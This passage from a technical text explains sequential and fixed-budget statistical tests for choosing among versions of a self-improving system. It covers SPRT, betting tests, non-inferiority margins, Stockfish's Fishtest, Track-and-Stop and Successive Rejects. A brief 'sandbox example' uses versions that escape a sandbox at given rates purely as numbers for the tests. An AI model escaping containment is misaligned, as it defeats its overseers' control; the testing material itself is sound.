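Garivier and Kaufmann prove that a more general threshold is valid for any number of versions, any way of choosing which one to run next, and both pass/fail and Gaussian scores. This generality makes tests longer. With two versions and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 36 in long tests, and the expected one-point lead would cross it only after about 730,000 runs. Setting ε to one point reduces this to about 180,000. For a single comparison with a margin chosen in advance, the SPRT needs far fewer runs.

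### Betting against the incumbent

In a betting test, the tester starts with an imaginary dollar and bets part of the current wealth on the candidate before each result. Suppose the tester runs the two versions in pairs and counts only the pairs in which exactly one succeeds. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins at most half of these on average. Each bet is 2% of the current wealth at even odds, so wealth is multiplied by 1.02 when the candidate wins and by 0.98 when the incumbent wins. The tester promotes the candidate if wealth ever reaches $20.

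At even odds, nobody can expect to make money by betting on a candidate that is no better. A gambler who starts with $1 and stops on reaching $20 still has an average final wealth of at most $1, and so can reach $20 in at most one test in 20. Ville's inequality generalizes this: if wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and cannot be expected to grow, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The tester may therefore check the wealth after every result and stop at any time for any reason, including an exhausted budget. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

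With a true one-point gain, the candidate wins 51% of the decisive pairs, and the 2% stake reaches $20 after about 60,000 runs on average. At this stake, each bet multiplies wealth by the likelihood ratio of a 51% chance against a 50% chance, so the test is the SPRT between zero and +1 without its lower threshold. A different stake changes how long the test takes, but the test stays valid. A 1% stake takes about 80,000 runs, while at 4% the losses cancel the gains, so wealth has no upward trend. The tester can also adjust the stake as results come in, provided each bet is placed before its result is known.

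A betting test limits false promotions, but it doesn't guarantee finding a real improvement, and it cannot establish that the candidate is not better. If the tester gives up while holding $3, the incumbent stays and the question remains open. This one-sided guarantee differs from δ-correctness, but it may suit a team that cares mostly about not adopting bad changes.

### Showing that a candidate is no worse

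Sometimes a candidate is attractive for reasons other than its score, such as being cheaper to run or easier to maintain, and the tester only wants to know that it is no worse than the current system. Failing to find a significant difference does not establish this, because a small enough test will miss almost any difference.

No finite test can rule out every possible loss, so the tester has to declare a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss, and then check whether the data rule out a loss that large. With a margin of one point, an SPRT between −1 and zero needs the same 53,000 runs as one between zero and +1. If the test instead required a proven improvement, a candidate whose true score is unchanged would almost always fail.

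Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, which uses less memory than the original, was equivalent to it. None had a numerical margin for equivalence set in advance. In Singh's own experiment, two compressed versions of the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems. Certifying them as equivalent within two points would have taken 2,730 problems.

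On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, Singh calculates that a three-point margin requires 962 questions, a two-point margin 2,164 and a one-point margin 8,656. Both versions answer every question, so the number of runs is double. These figures assume typical disagreement between the versions and no true difference in accuracy. Even a small true loss raises them, because the difference between that loss and the margin is smaller and harder to detect.

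Singh's formula is intended for claims of equivalence, but it better fits the one-sided claim that a model is "no worse by more than the margin". With the number of questions it prescribes, two equal models have an 80% chance of passing a test of that claim. Equivalence also requires passing the test in the opposite direction, and equal models would pass both only about 60% of the time with the same number of questions. An 80% chance of certifying equivalence within two points on MMLU would take roughly 3,000 questions.

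For rare failures, a tester may care more about keeping the failure rate below an absolute limit than about beating the incumbent. If a version fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3.0. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean runs support a limit of 1%, and 30,000 support a limit of one in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

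Showing that a version's failure rate is below a fixed threshold takes far fewer runs than ranking two versions. When the incumbent fails once in 1,000 runs, confirming that a candidate has halved that rate takes at least 50,000 runs, but 3,000 runs without a failure are enough to show that a version's rate is below one in 1,000.

But a version that only just meets the limit will nearly always fail this test. To have a 95% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure, a version needs a true failure rate of about one in 585,000, nearly 60 times lower than the limit. A tester who restarts the count after every failure until 30,000 runs in a row succeed will eventually pass any version whose failure rate is below 100%.

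### How Stockfish accepts patches

Developers of the open-source chess engine Stockfish have used sequential tests on a large scale. They submit a modified version, called a patch, to a system named Fishtest, which uses volunteers' computers to play games between the patched engine and the current one. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the system uses a generalized SPRT, which estimates unknown quantities, such as the variability of the results, from the games.

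A patch normally has to pass two tests. In the short one, each engine has ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move, and in the long one it has six times as much. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the bounds as 0 and 2 Elo for the short test and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long one. Elo is the usual scale of playing strength in chess, but Fishtest uses a normalized version, in which one unit is about 0.29% of the standard deviation of a game's result, so a test's expected length doesn't depend on how often the engines draw. The evidence thresholds are ±2.94, so the error probability is 5% at each bound.

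Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) reproduces the test record for a set of parameter changes that passed with the same pairs of bounds, though at slower speeds than usual. In the first test, the new version won 20,207 games, lost 19,894 and drew 38,071, for an average score of 50.2%. It passed that test after 78,172 games and the second after another 44,360. Given how much the scores in these games vary, two normalized Elo is about 0.12 percentage points of average score. Distinguishing a gain that small from zero with independent pass/fail runs near 50% would take around 3.5 million runs. Chess tests need far fewer games because many are drawn, they are played in pairs that reduce the noise, and each compares the two versions directly.

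The bounds also determine which patches pass. The figures below assume that a patch has the same true gain at both speeds. They use the approximation in Stockfish's documentation, which treats the running total as a random walk with a steady drift.

| True gain, normalized Elo | Chance of passing both tests | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | below 0.01% | 88,000 |
| 0 | 0.06% | 166,000 |
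| 1 | 9% | 373,000 |
| 2 | 77% | 372,000 |
| 3 | 98% | 204,000 |

Because a patch must pass two tests in a row, a useless one is promoted only about once in 1,700 attempts, and 95% of useless patches never reach the second, longer test. The drawback is that Fishtest also rejects about nine in ten patches that would add one Elo, and it plays more games to test them than any other patches in the table.

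The records of accepted patches are consistent with these figures, although they omit most failures. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025) lists a new neural network that passed after 114,880 short games and 113,268 long ones. Another update recorded by Next Chess Move took 130,720 short games and 51,144 long ones. The number of games varies widely between tests. Two search changes committed seven minutes apart passed their short tests after 35,872 and 263,680 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250928-1856* (2025) and *Dev Builds » 20250928-1849* (2025).

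Patches that simplify the code face a non-inferiority test instead, with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 Elo. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* warns that even a neutral simplification can fail. By the same approximation, it fails each test about 10% of the time. A change to the way the engine prunes its search, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026), had 65,927 wins and 65,943 losses in a long test of 253,488 games. It still passed because the results were good enough to reject a loss of 1.75 Elo.

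The maintainers ask developers never to stop a standard test early unless they discover a critical bug. They also treat the verdict as advice, and may reject a change that passes or accept one that fails. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) records a change that passed its short test, failed the long one after 75,360 games and was still added to the code. With the change, the engine had found forced checkmates in 3,437 test positions, compared with 3,337 for the existing version. The error rates in the table therefore apply to the tests, not to the full set of accepted changes.

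Weaker engines use wider bounds. The Chess Programming Wiki suggests 0 and 3 Elo for the top 30 engines, 0 and 5 for the top 200, and 0 and 10 for the rest. The number of games scales with the inverse square of the distance between the bounds, so on the same scale a test between 0 and 10 needs only a twenty-fifth as many games as Stockfish's short test, or about 6,400 for a useless patch. New engines can use such a coarse test because they still have large improvements to find. Stockfish now needs much finer tests to detect smaller improvements. These improvements add up, and Stockfish reports that version 19 is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18.

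## Finding the best of many candidates at a set confidence

Stockfish's developers test each patch separately against the current engine. The people running a self-improving system could likewise test each of ten simultaneous candidates separately against the incumbent. But if each comparison has a 5% chance of promoting a worse candidate, the chance of promoting at least one can reach 40%. And if three candidates pass, the tests don't show which of them is best. A joint test of the incumbent and all ten candidates can identify one winner and keep the overall error probability at 5%.

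### What each rival adds to the cost

Kaufmann and colleagues give a lower bound for such tests in their Theorem 4. Number the K versions from best to worst, with true scores μ₁ > μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μ_K. For δ up to 0.15, the average total number of runs is at least

[1/KL(μ₁, μ₂) + 1/KL(μ₂, μ₁) + 1/KL(μ₃, μ₁) + … + 1/KL(μ_K, μ₁)] × ln(1/(2.4δ)).

The proof applies the one-arm argument from the two-version case to each version. For example, raising the third-best version's score to just above the best version's shows that a δ-correct procedure must run the third-best version at least ln(1/(2.4δ))/KL(μ₃, μ₁) times on average. For the best version, the proof lowers its score to just below the runner-up's. The formula is the sum of these minimums.

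Each rival adds its own term to the lower bound, and that term is large only if the rival is close to the best. Suppose the best version succeeds on 51% of tasks, one rival on 50% and nine others on 41%. At δ = 0.05, the best version and its close rival need at least 10,600 runs each, while the nine weak versions need about 106 each, or 950 in all. If all ten rivals were at 50%, each of the eleven versions would need 10,600 runs, for a total of about 117,000. Finding the best candidate therefore takes many runs when many of the others are nearly as good, which is likely when they are all small edits of the same program.

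Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, considered a tester who has n coins of unknown bias and must name one within ε of the best, with an error probability of at most δ. In the worst case, the average number of tosses grows at least in proportion to (n/ε²) × ln(1/δ), and a procedure called median elimination needs only a constant factor more. They also proved a bound with a separate term for each coin, proportional to one over the square of the gap between its bias and the best coin's, with gaps smaller than ε counted as ε.

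Theorem 4 improves on this second bound. Mannor and Tsitsiklis's sum leaves out coins far worse than the best, its constant is not fully explicit, and their proof requires δ below about 0.00004. Their worst-case bound has explicit constants but is very loose. At δ = 0.001, it guarantees only about 140 tosses of each coin one point behind the best, compared with about 30,000 from Theorem 4. Part of the difference arises because their tester has the easier task of naming any coin less than a point worse than the best.

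### The best way to divide the runs

For two versions, changing one score at a time gave a bound only half as large as changing both, and Theorem 4 has the same weakness. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, removed this weakness by considering all alternative sets of scores together.

*On the complexity of All ε-Best Arms Identification* (2022) describes this kind of bound as a game between two players. The tester decides what share of the runs each version will get. An adversary then looks at the shares and chooses the alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the actual scores, subject to the condition that a different version is best. The payoff is the average evidence per run against that alternative, which the tester wants to make large and the adversary small. If w₁, …, w_K are the shares and λ₁, …, λ_K the alternative scores,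 the value of the game is

1/T\* = max over w, min over λ, of [w₁ KL(μ₁, λ₁) + … + w_K KL(μ_K, λ_K)].

T\*, called the characteristic time, is the average number of runs needed to collect one unit of evidence against the worst alternative when the tester divides the runs as well as possible. Any δ-correct procedure needs at least T\* × KL(δ, 1 − δ) runs on average. This follows because the lemma behind the two-version bound applies to every alternative, including the worst one for the shares of runs the procedure uses, and those shares can't do better than the best possible ones.

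Take the case of eleven versions, with the best at 51% and ten rivals at 50%. The adversary gains nothing by moving all the scores, since one rival overtaking the best is enough to change the answer. It therefore picks one rival and moves that version and the best to a common value, leaving the other nine alone. If the best version has share w₁ and the rival has share w, the evidence per run is

w₁w/(w₁ + w) × Δ²/(2σ²),

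where σ² is 0.25 for pass/fail results near 50%. The tester should give all ten rivals the same share, because the adversary would otherwise pick the one with the fewest runs. The best version should get more than any of them, because its runs count in all ten comparisons. The optimum is √10 times as many runs for the best version as for each rival, or 24% of the total for the best and 7.6% for each rival. This gives

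T\* = 2σ²(1 + √10)²/Δ²,

or about 86,600. Multiplying by ln(1/(2.4δ)), as in Theorem 4, gives a minimum of about 184,000 runs at δ = 0.05, some 57% more than Theorem 4 requires. The expression KL(δ, 1 − δ) is slightly tighter and raises the two bounds to about 146,000 and 230,000.

The same formulas show how the cost changes with the number of rivals, all of them one point behind the best.

| Rivals | Theorem 4 | Best division of runs | Equal division | Best version's share in the best division |
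|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,200 | 42,400 | 42,400 | 50% |
| 10 | 117,000 | 184,000 | 233,000 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.07 million | 1.28 million | 2.14 million | 9% |

With one rival, the characteristic time gives the same bound as for two versions. Ten rivals raise the minimum number of runs by a factor of 4.3 rather than ten, because all the comparisons share the runs of the best version. As the number of rivals grows, the minimum approaches 10,600 runs per rival and Theorem 4 becomes nearly exact. Dividing the runs equally among the versions requires no extra runs with one rival, but approaches twice the minimum with many.

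Weak rivals add few runs under either bound. In the earlier case of one rival at 50% and nine at 41%, the characteristic time gives a minimum of about 43,400 runs, only 1,000 more than for the best version and its close rival alone. For Gaussian scores with equal variances, Garivier and Kaufmann show that the characteristic time is always between one and two times the sum in Theorem 4. The characteristic time generally has no simple formula, but a computer can find it quickly by searching for a single number.

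When success rates are far apart, the runner-up should sometimes get more runs than the best version. With true rates of 50%, 10% and 2%, the best division gives the runner-up 42% of the runs and the best version 39%. Nobody can calculate these shares in advance, because they depend on the true rates that the test is meant to measure.

### Track-and-Stop

Garivier and Kaufmann's procedure, Track-and-Stop, estimates the best shares as it goes along. It repeats four steps:

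1. Estimate each version's success rate from the results so far.
2. Compute the shares that would be best if these estimates were exactly right.
3. Run the version that is furthest behind its share. However, if any version has had fewer than about √t − K/2 of the t runs so far, run the one with the fewest.
4. Compare the leading version with each rival by the generalized likelihood ratio, and stop when the evidence against every rival exceeds a threshold.

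It then names the leader, whose observed score will tend to be a little too high because luck helps a version to lead.

The minimum number of runs in step 3 protects against an unlucky start. If the best version fails its first few tasks, the computed shares may give it almost no further runs, leaving little chance to correct the estimate. With eleven versions, the minimum is only about 310 runs of each after 100,000 in total. Without these forced runs, the procedure may also never stop when the second-best and third-best versions are tied, as in the example above.

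As δ approaches zero, the average number of runs divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T\*, so no δ-correct procedure can do better in that limit. The result is weaker at practical error levels. For pass/fail scores, Garivier and Kaufmann prove that the procedure is δ-correct with the threshold ln(2t(K − 1)/δ), which includes the factor K − 1 because each of the K − 1 inferior versions could look better than the best by chance. With eleven versions at δ = 0.05, and runs divided optimally from the start, the expected evidence passes this threshold only after about 1.8 million runs, nearly ten times the lower bound of 184,000. The lower, unproven threshold from the two-version simulations, ln((1 + ln t)/δ), would reduce this to about 490,000, and even that threshold seemed overcautious in Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations.

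One experiment compared Track-and-Stop with other procedures on four versions with success rates of 50%, 45%, 43% and 40%, at δ = 0.1. The best allocation gives these versions 42%, 39%, 14% and 6% of the runs, so about four-fifths should go to the two leading versions. Over 3,000 simulated tests, two variants of Track-and-Stop needed about 4,000 runs on average, compared with a lower bound of about 1,400. KL-LUCB, an older method based on confidence intervals, needed 8,400 runs, and KL-Racing, a racing method, needed 9,600.

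Racing methods run all the surviving versions equally often and drop the worst when the evidence against it is strong enough. This is easier to set up than tracking shares. Much of the older method's inefficiency came from its test for dropping a version, and when Garivier and Kaufmann changed that test to the likelihood ratio, racing needed only 4,500 runs. But on five versions at 30%, 21%, 20%, 19% and 18%, racing took 3,100 runs, while Track-and-Stop took about 1,400. Racing has to run the last two survivors equally often, whereas here the best version should get a third of the runs and the runner-up a quarter.

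Racing with a good stopping rule may therefore be adequate for ranking a handful of candidates when two of them are well ahead of the rest. Tracking the shares saves more samples when one candidate leads many others that perform similarly.

### Finding out how far behind the rivals are

The characteristic time measures how many runs are needed to reach the set confidence, a number proportional to ln(1/δ). A procedure may also need runs to learn which rivals are close. A few hundred runs are enough to drop a version ten points behind, but the tester doesn't know beforehand which versions are that far behind.

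Chen and Li conjectured in 2016 that a quantity called gap entropy measures this extra sampling. Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026) proved the conjecture for Gaussian scores in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*, with a computer-checked proof of the main theorems. Aronow and colleagues proved it independently at about the same time.

To calculate the gap entropy, sort the rivals into groups so that gaps within a group differ by less than a factor of two. Let H be the sum of 1/Δ² over all rivals, and let p_k be the fraction of H that comes from group k. The gap entropy, Ent, is the sum of p_k ln(1/p_k). For scores with variance 1 and δ below 0.1, the minimum average number of runs is then between two constant multiples of

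H × [ln(1/δ) + Ent].

This average is over both the noise and every possible order of the versions, so a procedure gains no advantage from happening to try the best version first.

A procedure that eliminates one group at a time, starting with the weakest, shows where the entropy comes from. Each stage could eliminate the best version by mistake, so the stages have to share the total error allowance δ. A sensible division gives stage k an allowance of δp_k, so that stages needing more runs get a larger share. The number of runs in stage k is then proportional to p_kH × ln(1/(δp_k)), and adding up the stages gives the expression above.

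If all the rivals are equally far behind, as in the eleven-version example, there is only one group and the entropy is zero. Now suppose 16 rivals are four points behind the best, four are two points behind and one is one point behind. Each group contributes a third of H, because halving the gap quadruples the samples needed for each rival, but each group has a quarter as many rivals as the one before. The entropy is then ln 3, or about 1.1, while ln(1/δ) is about 3.0 at δ = 0.05.

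This extra sampling is unlikely to matter much in evaluating AI systems. The entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of groups, and each new group requires gaps about half the size of the last group's. Yao and colleagues' explicit lower bound is the larger of an entropy term and a certainty term. At δ = 0.05, the entropy would raise that bound only if it exceeded 21, which would take more than a billion groups. The theorem is more useful for showing that adapting to unknown gaps takes few extra samples, although the constants in the matching procedure are large and the paper does not try to reduce them. The procedure also needs extra samples for the closest pair, by the same double-logarithmic factor that arises with two versions.

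### Accepting a version close to the best

Ranking near-ties takes most of the samples, and the ranking may matter little. If two candidates are both about five points better than the incumbent and differ by a tenth of a point, a team loses almost nothing by adopting the worse one. It can set a tolerance ε, as in the two-version case, and accept any version within ε of the best.

For Gaussian scores, Garivier and Kaufmann replace Δ with Δ + ε in the two-version sample complexity. The same change applies to the characteristic time, where every rival's gap grows by ε. In the eleven-version example, setting ε to one point doubles the effective gap to two points and cuts the characteristic time to a quarter. If the rivals are five points behind, the same tolerance cuts it by only about 30%.

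With this tolerance, all eleven versions in the example are acceptable, so a tester could pick one at random and be right. The test still takes many runs because the tester doesn't know this and has to rule out the possibility that some other version is more than a point better.

The lower bound is also less informative at ordinary error levels when several answers are acceptable. *Choosing Answers in ε-Best-Answer Identification for Linear Bandits* (2022) states it only in the limit as δ approaches zero. The two-world argument relies on a procedure giving one particular answer at least 95% of the time. When ten answers are acceptable, a procedure may give each of them 10% of the time. It takes very little evidence to give an answer 10% of the time in one world and at most 5% of the time in another. At δ = 0.05, the true minimum may therefore be well below a quarter of 184,000.

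### Looking for one improvement

A self-improving system can make progress by finding any candidate better than the incumbent, even if it isn't the best. If there is none, the system needs to establish that reliably. Researchers call this problem good-arm identification or 1-identification. In the standard version, the tester knows a threshold μ₀ and has to name one arm whose mean is above it, or answer "none" if every arm's mean is below it.

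Jourdan and Réda (2023), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*, argue that such a threshold is often easier to choose than a meaningful ε. They show that for Gaussian scores, as δ approaches zero, the number of runs is at least 2σ²/Δ² × ln(1/δ) if at least one arm is above the threshold, where Δ is the best arm's lead over the threshold. If no arm is above it, the bound is the sum of such terms over all the arms, because each has to be ruled out separately.

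In practice the threshold is the incumbent's score. If the tester doesn't know that score exactly, they must run the incumbent too, which raises the total number of runs. The table gives the minimum number of runs for an incumbent at 50% and ten candidates, again with δ = 0.05 and the factor ln(1/(2.4δ)). The last two columns exclude the runs needed to search for a good candidate, and their figures for ten equally good candidates are only the leading terms for small δ.

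| Candidates' true rates | Name the best version | Find one better than the incumbent, score unknown | Find one better than the incumbent, score known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 49% | 184,000 | 184,000 | 106,000 |
| One at 51%, nine at 49% | 70,000 | 42,400 | 10,600 |
| All ten at 51% | No finite number | 42,400 | 10,600 |

Looking for any improvement, rather than the best candidate, saves the most samples when several good candidates are of similar quality. In the last row, a δ-correct procedure for naming the best would almost never stop, while one that only has to find an improvement can concentrate its samples on any of the ten. In the first row, looking for any improvement saves no samples if the incumbent's score is unknown, because "no candidate is better" means the same as "the incumbent is the best version". A system that has already made its easy improvements is likely to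 face the first-row case often, since most of its new proposals will be useless or harmful.

Knowing the incumbent's score reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of four when one candidate is better. A team may know this score if the incumbent has been in use for a long time. After 100,000 runs, the standard error of its success rate is about 0.16 percentage points, and after a million it is 0.05. Those runs help only if their tasks came from the same distribution as the tasks in the new test.

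A simple approach treats the threshold as an extra arm and looks for the best arm. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, point out that this wastes runs comparing the candidates with one another. Jourdan and Réda's procedure, APGAI, avoids such comparisons. If any candidate's average is above the threshold, it runs the candidate with the strongest evidence of being good; otherwise, it runs the one with the weakest evidence of being bad.

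The tester also has to find the good candidate among the others, and this part of the cost does not depend on δ. Li and Cheung (2025), in *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, gave upper and lower bounds that nearly match when only one candidate is good. Their 2026 paper covers any number of good candidates. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimum for scores with variance 1 is the smallest value, over all good candidates j, of

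ln(1/δ)/(μⱼ − μ₀)² + H(j).

The candidates are again in order from best to worst, so j is also the number of candidates at least as good as candidate j. The left-hand term is the cost of confirming that candidate j is above the threshold. H(j) is the cost of finding a candidate of that quality, and is defined as

H(j) = (1/j) × the sum over all candidates a of 1/max{(μⱼ − μₐ)², (μₐ − μ₀)²}.

The factor 1/j appears because a tester looking for any one of j good candidates among K has to examine only about K/j candidates, chosen at random.

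Suppose some of 100 candidates are one point better than the incumbent and the rest are one point worse. In units of 1/Δ², the search term is about 26 if one candidate is good and about 3 if ten are. The confirmation term at δ = 0.05 is 3. So if good candidates are rare, most of the runs are spent finding one. These figures show only how the number of runs scales, because the theorem leaves out large constants and its proof requires δ below 10⁻⁸.

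Li and Cheung's matching procedure puts the candidates in random order and forms groups from the first one, the first two, the first four and so on, up to the full set. It searches all the groups in parallel and stops as soon as it confirms a good candidate in any of them. If good candidates are common, a small group will probably contain one, and the procedure finishes without examining most of the others. It may conclude that there is no good candidate only from the search of the full set.

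Mannor and Tsitsiklis had found a similar split between search and confirmation in a different problem. If the tester knows the biases of n coins but not which coin has which bias, the worst-case average number of flips is proportional to (n + ln(1/δ))/ε² instead of n ln(1/δ)/ε². The tester can pick a likely coin with little certainty and then confirm it, so only the confirmation needs more flips as δ falls.

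A tester can also use the formula for 1-identification to decide when to settle for a smaller improvement. Suppose one of the 100 candidates is two points better than the incumbent, 20 are one point better and the rest are one point worse. Confirming the two-point improvement takes a quarter as many samples as confirming a one-point improvement, but its search term is about 29, compared with 1.9 for finding any of the 21 good candidates. At δ = 0.05, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total is about 30 for the larger improvement and 5 for a smaller one. A tester could complete several rounds of one-point improvements with the samples needed to find the two-point improvement, provided that later rounds offered equally good candidates.

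## Choosing a version when the number of runs is fixed

A team with only enough computing time for T runs must name a version when they are finished, however close the scores are. It can't keep testing until the evidence is strong enough. With two versions, the obvious plan is to give each half the runs and name the one with the higher score. The table shows how often this plan picks the worse version when both succeed on about half of all tasks and ties are settled by a coin toss.

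| Runs of each version | 0.5-point gap | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 46% | 42% | 34% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 33% | 19% | 1.3% |
| 5,000 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | below 0.001% |
| 20,000 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.003% | below 0.001% |

Halving the gap has the same effect as cutting the runs to a quarter, which is why 16% appears three times.

The tester doesn't know the gap, so they can't calculate their chance of choosing the worse version. They can still put an upper limit on the expected simple regret, which is the gap multiplied by that chance. This regret is greatest at a moderate gap, because a mistake is unlikely when the gap is large and matters little when it is small. With 1,000 runs of each version, the expected regret is at most 0.38 points, reached when the gap is about 1.7 points. With 200 runs of each, it is at most 0.85 points.

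Choosing the higher scorer treats the two versions alike. A team that worries more about false promotions than about missed improvements can instead require a minimum lead. With 1,000 runs of each version, requiring a lead of at least 3.7 points would promote an equally good candidate about 5% of the time, but it would also reject a candidate that is truly one point better about 88% of the time.

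### How fast the error falls with two versions

Kaufmann and colleagues judge a fixed-budget method by how fast its error probability shrinks as T grows. For good methods it eventually behaves like e^(−rT), and a larger r is better. Their Theorem 12 gives an upper limit on r for any method whose error probability tends to zero on every problem. The limit is the smallest value, over all reversed worlds, of the larger of

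KL(reversed score of version 1, actual score of version 1) and KL(reversed score of version 2, actual score of version 2).

The fixed-confidence bound has the same form, except that the two distributions in each divergence trade places.

The actual and reversed worlds swap places in the KL divergence because the two settings involve different events. A fixed-confidence tester collects results from the actual world until they rule out the reversed world, so the relevant quantity is the average evidence that actual results provide. A fixed-budget tester makes a mistake when the actual world happens to produce results typical of the reversed one. If a version's true success rate is p, the chance that n runs show a success rate near q is roughly e^(−n·KL(q, p)). The order can matter because the divergence is generally asymmetric.

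For Gaussian scores with known standard deviations, the order makes no difference. The best rate is r = Δ²/(2(σ₁ + σ₂)²), and a tester can reach it by dividing the runs in proportion to the standard deviations. In the fixed-confidence bound, 1/r multiplies ln(1/δ), so the two settings have the same complexity. Pass/fail scores near 50% have almost the same formulas, so each further cut in the error probability eventually requires about as many runs in either setting.

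When the success rates are unknown, stopping early loses the advantage it has in Wald's test, at least as the error probabilities approach zero.

At larger error probabilities, a test with a fixed number of runs can need fewer runs than a δ-correct test because the tester doesn't have to certify the answer. In the earlier example of two training procedures one point apart, a δ-correct test needs at least 17 training runs on average at δ = 0.05. With a fixed budget, six runs of each procedure, 12 in all, are enough to pick the better one with a 4% chance of error.

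For pass/fail scores, Kaufmann and colleagues prove in Theorem 14 that the fixed-budget complexity is strictly smaller. If a tester splits the runs evenly between versions with success rates p and q, the error probability is at most e^(−rT), with

r = −ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

For rates of 50% and 51%, r is within 0.1% of the fixed-confidence value I∗. The difference is larger when the rates are far apart. For the 39% and 3.1% in the earlier sandbox example, r is 0.129 per run, about 16% higher than the I∗ of 0.111. With 30 runs of each of those versions, the chance of ranking them wrongly is below 0.05%.

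Theorem 13 shows that fixed shares chosen to suit the true success rates reach the best possible r. In the sandbox example, giving about 58% of the runs to the version that escapes 39% of the time would raise r by only 3% over an even split, so an even split is close to the best possible. To choose the better shares, the tester would have to know both rates in advance, which would make the test unnecessary.

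These rates describe how the error probability falls over many runs, but they can estimate it poorly in smaller tests. For a one-point gap and 2,000 runs in total, e^(−rT) is 90%, while the true error probability is 33%. When planning a test of ordinary size, it is better to calculate the error directly, as in the table.

### Whether another method can beat an even split

An adaptive method could estimate the success rates as it goes and move towards the ideal shares, perhaps gaining part of that 3%. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023), in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, proved that if a method's error falls faster than under even splitting for some pair of pass/fail success rates, it must fall more slowly for another pair.

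The proof has two steps. The first shows that if a method does at least as well as even splitting for every pair of versions, it must itself split the runs evenly when the two versions are nearly tied. If it favoured one version in near-ties at some success rate, there would be a pair of versions for which that uneven split is wrong, and whose misleading results look just like those from such a near-tie.

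The second step is about how errors happen when the versions are not tied. The most likely misleading results are those in which both versions appear to have the same success rate. Given such results, the method splits the runs evenly, as it would in a real near-tie. Its chance of picking the wrong version is therefore no smaller than under even splitting, whatever it does when the results are clearer.

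The theorem covers two versions with pass/fail scores and very large budgets. Wang and colleagues conjecture that it extends to other single-parameter families of distributions. The theorem doesn't settle whether an adaptive method could do better at a particular budget, but there is almost nothing to gain when pass rates are near 50%.

### Dropping the weaker candidates early

With three or more versions, the standard fixed-budget methods remove candidates in stages and give their runs to those that remain.

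Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced Successive Rejects, which divides a test of K versions into K − 1 phases. In each phase it runs all the surviving versions until they reach a set number of runs, then removes the one with the lowest average score. By the end of phase k, every survivor has had about

(T − K)/(L × (K + 1 − k)) runs, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

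The procedure chooses the last version remaining. During phase k, K + 1 − k versions remain, so each one's total number of runs grows in inverse proportion to that count.

With a budget of 22,000 runs for the incumbent and ten candidates, an even split would give each version 2,000. Successive Rejects removes one version after each has had 794 runs, another when the remaining versions have had 873 each, and a third at 970 each. The last two versions get 4,364 runs each.

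Sequential Halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) introduced in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, removes about half the versions at a time. It divides the budget equally among roughly log₂ K stages and runs all the survivors equally often within each stage. With the same 11 versions and 22,000 runs, there are four stages of 5,500 runs:

| Stage | Versions in the test | New runs of each | Versions kept |
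|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 500 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 916 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,833 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,750 | 1 |

The two finalists get 5,999 runs each. Rounding leaves five runs unused. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) would divide these between the finalists. Testing in a few large batches is convenient when a team can run many tasks in parallel. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests its new agents in stages.

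How much this helps depends on how many versions are close to the best. The earlier example had a best version at 51%, one rival at 50% and nine at 41%. With 22,000 runs, the wrong version is chosen about 26% of the time if the runs are split evenly, about 18% with Successive Rejects, and about 14% with Sequential Halving if it pools the results from all its stages. The weak versions almost never cause a mistake, so the methods differ mainly in how many runs they leave for the top two.

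Even splitting can beat Successive Rejects when all ten rivals are at 50%, one point behind the best version. Wang and colleagues derived the exact rate at which the error of Successive Rejects falls for very large budgets. By their formula, that rate is about 28% lower here than under even splitting. Successive Rejects drops its first version when each has had only about 40% of its even share of runs, and the best version may by chance have the lowest score at that point. In their own example, where three versions have success rates of 50%, 30% and 30%, even splitting wins by about 1%.

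Splitting the runs evenly can still be beaten when there are three or more versions and their scores are Gaussian with equal variance. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) cites an elimination method, constructed by Imbens and colleagues in 2025, that dominates even splitting in this setting.

Audibert and colleagues also proved a guarantee for any budget. The error probability of Successive Rejects is at most

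(K(K − 1)/2) × e^(−(T − K)/(L·H₂)),

where H₂ is the largest value of i/Δᵢ² over the versions, numbered from best to worst, and Δᵢ is the distance of version i from the best. For ten rivals one point behind, H₂ is 110,000, and the guarantee falls below 5% only after about 1.9 million runs. Yet with even splitting, 365,000 runs are enough in that case. The guarantee shows how the number of runs scales with the gaps and the number of versions, but it is a bad way to set a budget.

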